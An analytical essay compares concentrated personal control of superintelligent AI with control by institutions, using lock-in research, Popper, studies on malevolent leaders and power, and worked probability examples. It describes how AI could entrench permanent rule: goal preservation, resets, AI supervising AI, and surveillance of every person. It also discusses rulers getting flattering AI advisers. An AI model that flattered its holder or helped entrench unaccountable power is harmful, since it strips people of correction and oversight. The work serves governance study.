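Death has limited how long any personal ruler can hold power, and advanced AI could remove that limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that medical advances might greatly extend healthy life. It also lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the dangers of that period. A ruler whom nobody can overthrow could therefore emerge within a few years of the medicine that would keep him alive.

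*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, cites two conflicting views on how much difference longer lives would make on their own. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

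The low estimate is less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes that dictators still face other threats. Suppose a ruler has an 8% chance each year of losing power to a coup or revolt and a 2% chance of dying. If neither risk changes with age, he can expect to rule for 10 years. Removing only the risk of death extends this to 12.5 years, while removing only the risk of coups and revolts extends it to 50. If he removes the risk of death and AI guards cut the risk of coups and revolts to a hundredth, he can expect to rule for 1,250 years.

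A ruler might also try to survive as a whole-brain emulation, a working digital copy of his mind. This could bring back the crown prince problem, because the copy would have his ambition as well as his memories and might try to take power while he was still alive. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so two copies of one person could come into conflict, each pursuing its own happiness.

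### How an institution could keep its goals

*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about institutions. Finnveden and colleagues assume AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and argue that an institution built from such AI could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this would be feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

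The first step is to preserve the goal. A written constitution records few of its founders' views, so later readers have to guess what the founders would have thought about a new problem. An institution could instead store an AI mind that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders. Keeping several copies and following the majority would protect it from hardware faults. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. The institution would store the copies in many places, because an earthquake or a meteor could damage every copy in one building.

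Next, the institution needs AI that actually pursues the goal. Nobody knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than today's developers do, because human-level AI would be enough. The institution could also spend years testing each system, since it could stop anyone else from using a faster, less reliable one.

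Even well-made AI might change its values as it learns about the world. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently, and compare their answers. Systems that have learned little could supervise those that have learned a lot. If an argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could keep the systems from encountering it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy, technology and social change, so that it never had to apply its founders' instructions to a situation the founders had not foreseen.

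Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that the institution already has uncontested economic and military power over the world. Its AI would do all the essential work, so workers could not hurt it by striking, and no general could betray it. It could assign one AI system to watch each person, though much less surveillance might be enough. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall. They are less sure about computer security, because a single successful hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power.

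Some of these claims are about technology and others are about politics.

| Claim | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI can store a complex goal without loss | Technical | Error correction and copies in many places |
| AI can pursue the goal faithfully | Technical | Solving alignment for roughly human-level AI |
| Its values need not change over time | Mostly technical | Resets and testing, and perhaps a decision to stop some kinds of inquiry |
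| One institution can dominate the world | Political | Agreement among most of the world's economic and military powers |
| Nobody on Earth can then overthrow it | Technical, once it dominates | Loyal AI, surveillance and secure computers |
| Somebody will want to build it | Political | The founders' motives and their ability to agree |

Finnveden and colleagues are fairly certain that goals could be stored and that a dominant institution could be defended, but less certain that AI's values could be controlled. They are especially confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could accept complete stagnation. Over billions of years, it might meet a stronger alien civilisation.

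The political claims seem weaker. Rival states have never agreed to create a single power over all of them, and as long as several states remain, each can disrupt the others. Finnveden and colleagues reply that AI might make agreement easier. Countries that distrust each other could jointly design AI to enforce a compromise and give it the military strength to do so. This would keep countries from breaking their promises, but each would have to be sure that nobody had secretly trained the AI to favour someone else.

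Leaders might also want more stability than they do now. If AI makes wars and shifts of power happen many times faster, a human leader could see several lifetimes of upheaval in a few years, and would have to make the world more stable just to live out his own life safely. Once he had done that, he might find it easy to make the stability last longer. Lock-in could happen this way without anyone deciding on it, as an institution that first planned for decades gradually extended its plans to centuries.

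AI could blur the distinction between individual and institutional holders. *AGI and Lock-in* says AI could preserve an institution's goals, such as always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. That group could be a single person. A dead founder's wishes would then govern through an organisation that has rules and offices but no office-holders whom anyone could persuade or replace.

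### What turnover is worth

Death and replacement end good rule as well as bad. A country that has forty rulers in a thousand years, each governing for 25 years with an 80% chance of governing well, can expect 200 years of bad government. If one ruler with the same 80% chance governs for all thousand years, the expected number is still 200, but the standard deviation is 400 years instead of about 63, and there is a one in five chance that every year is bad. In this example, turnover doesn't improve the average, but it prevents the choice of one ruler from determining the quality of government for the whole thousand years.

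The same arithmetic applies to an institution with a fixed purpose. If its founders choose a bad goal and nothing can change it afterwards, replacing every director makes no difference.

This argument for turnover holds only if the next ruler can repair the damage. It fails if a single bad ruler could cause human extinction or make his rule permanent, because a long series of rulers will almost certainly include a bad one. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a state that cannot change will eventually enter one. Supporters of a good ruler could therefore argue that he should lock in his values before someone worse can.

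A holder could take the less drastic step of making only the means of correction permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It might permanently forbid anyone to abolish elections while leaving everything else for voters to decide. This still requires much of the technology that a tyrant would use, and founders could easily describe their own opinions as necessary protections for democracy. But a mistake about taxes or religion would last only until enough people wanted to correct it.

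Holders could also limit how long their orders last. A developer could train AI to stop following a leader's instructions when he dies or leaves office, unless his successor renews them. A board could adopt this rule and require a large majority to repeal it. An individual holder could adopt it too, but he could cancel it at any time and would have the strongest reason to do so when he was old or ill.

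## The unknown character of future holders

An institution that controls powerful AI today will later pass that control to people nobody can yet name. Supporters of individual control treat this as a reason to prefer a person, because outsiders can judge a founder's character from his past decisions and from talking to people who have worked for him. They cannot do the same for whoever will chair a company's board in 2060.

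The objection becomes more serious the longer the institution lasts. Each handover risks putting someone vicious in charge, so an institution that survives for centuries will almost certainly have a terrible leader at some point. If one person whom everyone has examined holds the power instead, the public takes that risk only once.

But the objection holds only if the public gets to choose which person has power. Musk, Zuckerberg and Liang control AI companies because they founded them, and nobody first asked whether their characters suited them to the job. A founder's character may be easier to study than a future chairman's, but that doesn't help the public if they can't act on what they find.

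### Planning for the worst office-holder

Hume's advice to design a constitution for knaves answers the objection, because such a constitution does not depend on its rulers' characters. The advice came from an older maxim that anyone planning a government should assume every man acts only from private interest. The maxim's proponents thought that people who relied on their rulers' kindness had no protection.

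Hume did not believe that most people were knaves, and he found it strange that the maxim to suppose every man a knave could be true in politics but false in fact. This is less strange if the maxim is a rule for limiting losses. A bank that thinks nearly all its managers are honest may still require two keys to open its vault, because the second key is a small inconvenience and can prevent a large theft if one manager is dishonest.

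The maxim that rulers should be assumed to be knaves may be too optimistic for AI. A knave wants something for himself, so others can restrain him with rewards and punishments. A ruler who enjoys cruelty, or who hates a rival enough to pay any fine, will not respond to these incentives in the same way. To survive such a leader, an institution would need rules that make some actions impossible for him as well as unprofitable.

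The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Plato had asked who should rule, and answered that the best people should, preferably the single best one. Popper thought this was the wrong question because, according to *Who Should Decide?* (2010), it is difficult to find a government whose goodness and wisdom people can rely on. He asked instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, as NZ Skeptics' *Popper's Theory of Democracy* (2023) explains. Stabroek News' *How can we minimise misrule?* (2016) divides this into two tasks, making misrule less likely and limiting its consequences when it happens.

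On this view, people should judge an institution by what its worst office-holder could do. They can do this without knowing who will chair the board in 2060, because they can already see which decisions need a vote, who can dismiss the chairman and who can retrain the AI.

In an article for The Economist, *From the archives* (Popper, 1988), Popper also argued that voters who have lived under a government are at least somewhat qualified to judge it, though they often judge wrongly. If they can peacefully dismiss a leader who behaves badly, they don't have to predict how a stranger will behave in office. This is less reassuring if a leader could use superintelligence to do irreversible harm in his first year. In that case, being able to block his decisions matters more than being able to dismiss him later.

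The same article gives a reason to be wary of controlling AI through a large board. Popper disliked coalition governments because each party can blame the others, so voters do not know whom to punish. If nine directors approve a dangerous release together, it may be similarly hard to say which of them should be removed. Requiring more people's consent makes a bad decision less likely but also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for one.

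Popper also objected to even benevolent dictators. He wrote that they take away everyone else's responsibility, and with it their human rights and duties. Someone who compares holders only by the harm they are likely to cause will give this no weight.

### How much harm the constraints must stop

An invented example shows how good an institution's constraints would have to be. Suppose that 2% of the people who might hold power over AI would be very bad holders, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones. If one person takes power and keeps it, the risk is 2%. If an institution has 25 successive heads, the chance that at least one of them is very bad is

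1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%

The institution has constraints, however, so a bad head cannot do everything he would do as sole ruler. If *f* is the share of his harm that gets past those constraints, the institution is safer when 40% × *f* is less than 2%, so the constraints must stop at least about 95% of the harm. That standard is demanding, which is why the objection deserves a serious answer.

The answer changes if power can corrupt people. Suppose the individual also has a 1% chance of turning bad in each of the 25 periods. His total risk is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.99²⁵, or about 24%. The institution is now safer if it lets through less than about 60% of the harm a bad head would do, which much weaker constraints could achieve.

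That figure slightly favors the institution, because its heads can also turn bad in office. If each head has the same 1% chance of turning bad during his one period, the chance of at least one bad head rises to 53%, and *f* must be below about 45%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of change.

| Chance of turning bad, per period | Individual's total risk | Highest safe *f* if only the individual can change | Highest safe *f* if heads can change too |
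|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 34% | 29% |
| 1% | 24% | 60% | 45% |
| 2% | 41% | No limit | 64% |

The comparison depends heavily on whether power changes people. Knowing an individual's character today helps a lot only if it will stay the same. Suppose careful study of one person reduces the chance that he is already bad from 2% to 0.5%. If people never change, the institution's constraints then have to stop almost 99% of a bad head's harm. But if he has a 1% chance of turning bad in each period, the highest safe *f* falls only from 60% to 57%.

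### Harm that lasts

The example treats a single bad head as equal to a bad individual who rules throughout. This makes sense if one period is long enough for a bad leader to cause human extinction or permanent tyranny, but much less sense if later leaders can repair the damage.

If power corrupts nobody, turnover does not change the expected total time under bad leaders. So if the harm is repairable and depends on how long a bad leader rules, an institution is as dangerous as an individual apart from its constraints, and any constraint that works makes it safer. Unknown successors are therefore mainly a concern when a single bad leader could do permanent harm.

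The example also assumes that the individual never dies. If each period lasts four years, the 25 periods span a century, so he would need far better medicine or heirs. A line of four rulers has about an 8% chance of including a bad one, which raises the highest safe *f* from 5% to about 20%, even if no ruler's character changes in office. The heirs' characters are also unknown in advance, and the public has little control over what a founder's grandchildren are like, even if it chooses a trustworthy founder.

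Treating each head as independent of the last is another simplification. A bad head could appoint his friends and weaken the rules, leaving his successors worse and less constrained. An institution can also recover and become stronger, as when Congress passed new limits on the executive after Watergate. *f* can change too, because replacing the people who might refuse a leader's orders with AI would let more of his harm through. Nobody has measured *f* for any company or government.

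Finally, the example leaves out good holders and incompetent ones. A good holder might do something wonderful that a board would have blocked, and a well-meaning but incompetent one might cause a disaster by mistake. Constraints on bad holders also restrain both.

### Who ends up with power

The 2% figure is invented, and the true figure may be higher among people who reach powerful positions than among the public. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that malevolent people often rise to power. They use "malevolent" for people with very high levels of at least some of the four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others and indifference to morality), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and lack of guilt) and sadism.

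People with these traits often crave power and fame, and the traits may help them gain power. In a violent struggle for control of a state, for example, someone who is reluctant to betray his friends is at a disadvantage. Althaus and Baumann cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao, among others, as examples, and suggest that such people may also be overrepresented among business leaders.

Even a moderate tendency of this kind could matter a great deal. If 2% of the public would be very bad holders, and they are five times as likely as everyone else to reach the top, they make up about 9% of those who get there. An institution with 25 successive heads would then have a 91% chance of getting at least one of them. An institution that fills its highest office by fierce competition should therefore plan on eventually having a very bad head, which is close to what Hume's maxim recommends. A single holder who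 won a similar competition would have a 9% chance of being very bad, so the institution would be safer if its constraints prevented more than about 90% of the harm a bad head would do.

Althaus and Baumann note that leaders chosen by lottery or hereditary succession would be malevolent as often as people in the general population. This might be better than a contest that rewards ruthlessness, though a good selection process could do better still. For instance, an AI company could fill a few seats on its safety committee by lot from a list of qualified people. It couldn't pick the best candidate for those seats, but ambition would no longer help anyone get one.

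The evidence for this argument is only suggestive. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who caused great harm, and overlook the same signs in others. Political chaos can help ruthless people take power, but it can also cause atrocities by itself. They also think extremist ideologies have probably had a much bigger effect on history than leaders' personalities. They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to dangers such as war and corruption "fairly weak". It gives some reason to think that dangerous people are overrepresented at the top, but not enough to tell whether they are five times as common there as elsewhere or one and a half times.

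Some people who worry about a single dominant AI project compare it to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which several wise characters refuse to take because they fear what its power would do to them. They argue that an organisation with that much power would attract people who want to control it. The scientists who join a small laboratory because they worry about dangerous AI may be quite different from the people who compete to run it once it is the most powerful organisation in the world.

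The good character of an institution's present directors is weak evidence about their successors, which supports the objection to institutions. An individual who cannot lose his job does not face rivals for it as directors do. But ambitious people will compete to be his adviser or his heir, and he may be a poor judge of them.

### Telling who is dangerous

History suggests that people cannot reliably recognise a dangerous character, so they may not be able to avoid choosing a bad individual. Althaus and Baumann note that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, trusted Hitler's sincerity for far too long. His successor, Winston Churchill, said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. President Harry Truman also believed that Stalin would keep his agreements. Some of these statements may have been diplomatic, but all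 three leaders had met the men they were judging and had strong reasons to judge them carefully.

Standard psychological tests are not much help in judging a future holder's character. The best-known checklist for psychopathy measures impulsiveness and sudden anger as well as cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, but Althaus and Baumann argue that cruel and manipulative people with good self-control are probably the most dangerous. Such people can lie on a questionnaire, and researchers rarely study them because they seldom seek treatment or go to prison.

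Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop tests that people cannot easily cheat. Former colleagues might be more reliable sources than the candidate, although a skilled manipulator may have charmed them too. Brain scans could one day show whether someone takes pleasure in another person's pain, but this would require a lot of scientific progress.

Suppose researchers developed a test that caught 80% of very bad candidates and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 would be very bad, and the test would flag 16 of them along with 98 others. If an institution rejected everyone flagged, the share of very bad candidates would fall from 2% to about 0.45%, and the chance of at least one very bad head in 25 would fall from 40% to 11%. The test would reduce an individual's initial risk by about the same proportion, but it could not detect a change after he took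 power. The institution could test each new head and adopt better tests as they became available.

Most people who failed the test would be innocent, and whoever ran it could use it to keep rivals out of office. Althaus and Baumann warn that a government might falsely label its opponents psychopaths. Organisations that needed the test might dislike even an accurate one, since some of these traits may help a leader negotiate, motivate employees or win votes.

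### Experiments on power

In the worked example, the rate at which power changes people matters more than anything else, and the best-known laboratory evidence about it has not held up well. In 2006 the psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues asked students to recall either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Those who had recalled having power were almost three times as likely to draw it facing the right way for themselves, and so backwards to anyone looking at them. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing things from other people's point of view.

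FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study, which was part of a large project in 2016 and found no evidence of the effect. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and ran similar versions online with American and British participants. Only the American online group's result was in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean no effect. These results are compatible with no effect or a modest one in either direction.

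These are failures of perspective-taking rather than greed or cruelty. Althaus and Baumann cite an experiment by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) that tested something closer to corruption. Volunteers acting as leaders divided money between themselves and their followers, and could increase their own share by making the whole group poorer. Those with more followers and more options made that choice more often. People who had scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

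*Power corrupts, but control does not* (Aleksandra Cislak and colleagues, 2018), another paper that Althaus and Baumann cite, distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life and associates only power over others with worse behaviour. The holder of superintelligence would have a great deal of both, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

Many experiments on power also compare people who feel powerful with people who feel powerless, with no neutral group, so a difference could mean that power makes people less considerate or that powerlessness makes them more careful. In most laboratory studies the feeling of power lasts for minutes, while a ruler might have it for fifty years. The experiments are a reason not to assume the rate of corruption is zero, but they can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% per period from one of 2%.

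People who make the One Ring comparison suggest that most people behave decently partly because they need the help and good opinion of others with roughly equal power. Someone who no longer needs anyone is free from that pressure, and their behaviour may change slowly, in a way that short experiments would probably miss. The same could happen to the members of an institution that no longer needs anyone outside it, although they would still need one another.

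### Would secure power make people better?

In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, argued that the usual view of power is wrong. He and a writer who uses the name cousin_it debated the question over a month, exchanging and revising their statements for about ten rounds, and still disagreed at the end. Herd also wrote a longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

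Herd starts from the claim that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. He argues that past rulers did terrible things mainly because they feared rivals, wanted their subjects' labour or land, or did not know what was happening. As an example of the last cause, he describes a Soviet official who promised Nikita Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed in later years.

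A ruler with obedient superintelligence and no rivals would be safe, would not need anyone's labour, and could make everyone else rich at almost no cost to himself. He would also have an honest adviser and centuries in which to reflect. Herd concludes that competition for power corrupts people but secure power probably improves them. He expects a good outcome in 90% to 99% of cases, and puts the risk of a truly horrible one at 1% to 10% for the people most likely to gain control.

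cousin_it replies that people have usually suffered more when their rulers were more powerful and less accountable. His main example is King Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the people of the Congo horribly during the same years. He argues that the difference in power explains the difference in treatment, since the ruler was the same man.

Leopold is a particularly useful case for comparing individuals with institutions. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who needed ministers and a parliament, while the Congo Free State was effectively his private property. In 1908, after an international outcry, the Belgian state took the colony from him. But other differences may also have affected how he treated the two populations. He made a fortune from Congolese rubber, and many Europeans of the time thought Africans mattered less. The example shows that one man can behave very differently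 in two positions, but not how much of the difference came from the lack of constraints.

Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with superintelligence would not need to exploit anyone for wealth. cousin_it thinks people could be worse off if the ruler did not need them. The early United States did not need Native Americans' labour, and this did not protect them. Herd replies that settlers wanted Native Americans' land, whereas a ruler with vast resources could easily spare land. cousin_it argues that such a ruler might still prefer creatures he had designed to existing people, or might force everyone to follow his religion.

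The two also disagree about advice. cousin_it expects rulers to demand an AI that agrees with them, as they have always wanted advisers who do. He cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's models not restrict it. A ruler who hears only agreement may come to see other people as less important or less real. Herd thinks a capable AI would flatter its holder only if asked, and that the holder would remember asking. But he concedes that leaders tend to collect flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions, and will therefore ask for flattery. This weakens his argument considerably, because honest advice is one of the main reasons he expects rulers to improve.

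A commenter called the essay wishful thinking, arguing that most wrongdoers hurt people for profit or pleasure, so past rulers are not excused because they seldom did it for the sake of cruelty. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive, and that a ruler needs only slightly more empathy than sadism to produce a good future when kindness requires almost no sacrifice. This reply addresses greed better than other motives. Another commenter observed that people who are safe and comfortable still worry about what others think of them. A ruler might want to control what people say and believe to protect his reputation. Herd accepted that this was a concern, but thought the easiest way for a ruler to be admired would be to give people what they wanted.

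Others questioned whether comfort leads to moral growth. People often change because something in their lives has gone wrong, and a ruler whose AI removed every difficulty might never feel the need to change. One commenter imagined giving such an AI to a three-year-old. He would get whatever he asked for and never have to mature, so there is no obvious reason to expect that he would become a good adult.

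Herd's argument relies partly on time, because a ruler with centuries to think will have many opportunities to ask for honest moral advice, but he will have as many to make a request that prevents it. Suppose that each year he has a 2% chance of asking his AI to help him become a better person, and a 1% chance of ordering it never to challenge him again. If whichever happens first is permanent, he has a one in three chance of never improving, however long he lives.

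Neither writer has direct evidence, because nobody has ever held secure and unlimited power. cousin_it has better historical evidence, but it comes from rulers who had enemies and needed their subjects' work. It supports the claim that unaccountable rulers are dangerous under similar conditions. Herd may be right that conditions would be different, but that makes the past a poorer guide and doesn't by itself make his optimistic prediction likely. He supports the prediction with general psychology and a few historical examples, and he says everything he knows about one of them, Russian serfdom, comes from asking AI models. He admits that his 1% to 10% is a personal guess.

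Even on Herd's figures, one ruler is not obviously safer than a constrained institution. If a single ruler and each of an institution's 25 heads have a 1% chance of being bad, the institution is safer when its constraints let through less than about 4.5% of the harm a bad head would otherwise do. If the chance is 10%, the limit is about 11%. Herd's optimism therefore means that the constraints must block more of the harm, but the institution can still be safer.

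Herd mostly compares one ruler with a world in which huge numbers of people have AI that can invent new weapons, which he considers more dangerous. cousin_it would rather spread AI widely, because he expects other people's AI to provide defences. Both would prefer that nobody build obedient superintelligence at present. If someone does, Herd expects that the sitting US president will probably end up in control, so he thinks people should put a lot of effort into the 2028 election. Voters would then have some of the choice that the objection to institutions assumes, though they would be choosing someone for a four-year office rather than for permanent rule.

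He also thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, because combining several people's wishes would remove most of the risk that horrible values prevail. If each of five people has an independent 2% chance of being very bad, the chance that at least three are is about 1 in 13,000, so the group is far safer than one person if its AI obeys only the majority. But the chance that at least one is very bad is almost 10%, so the group is about five times as dangerous as one person if any member can take control of the AI alone.
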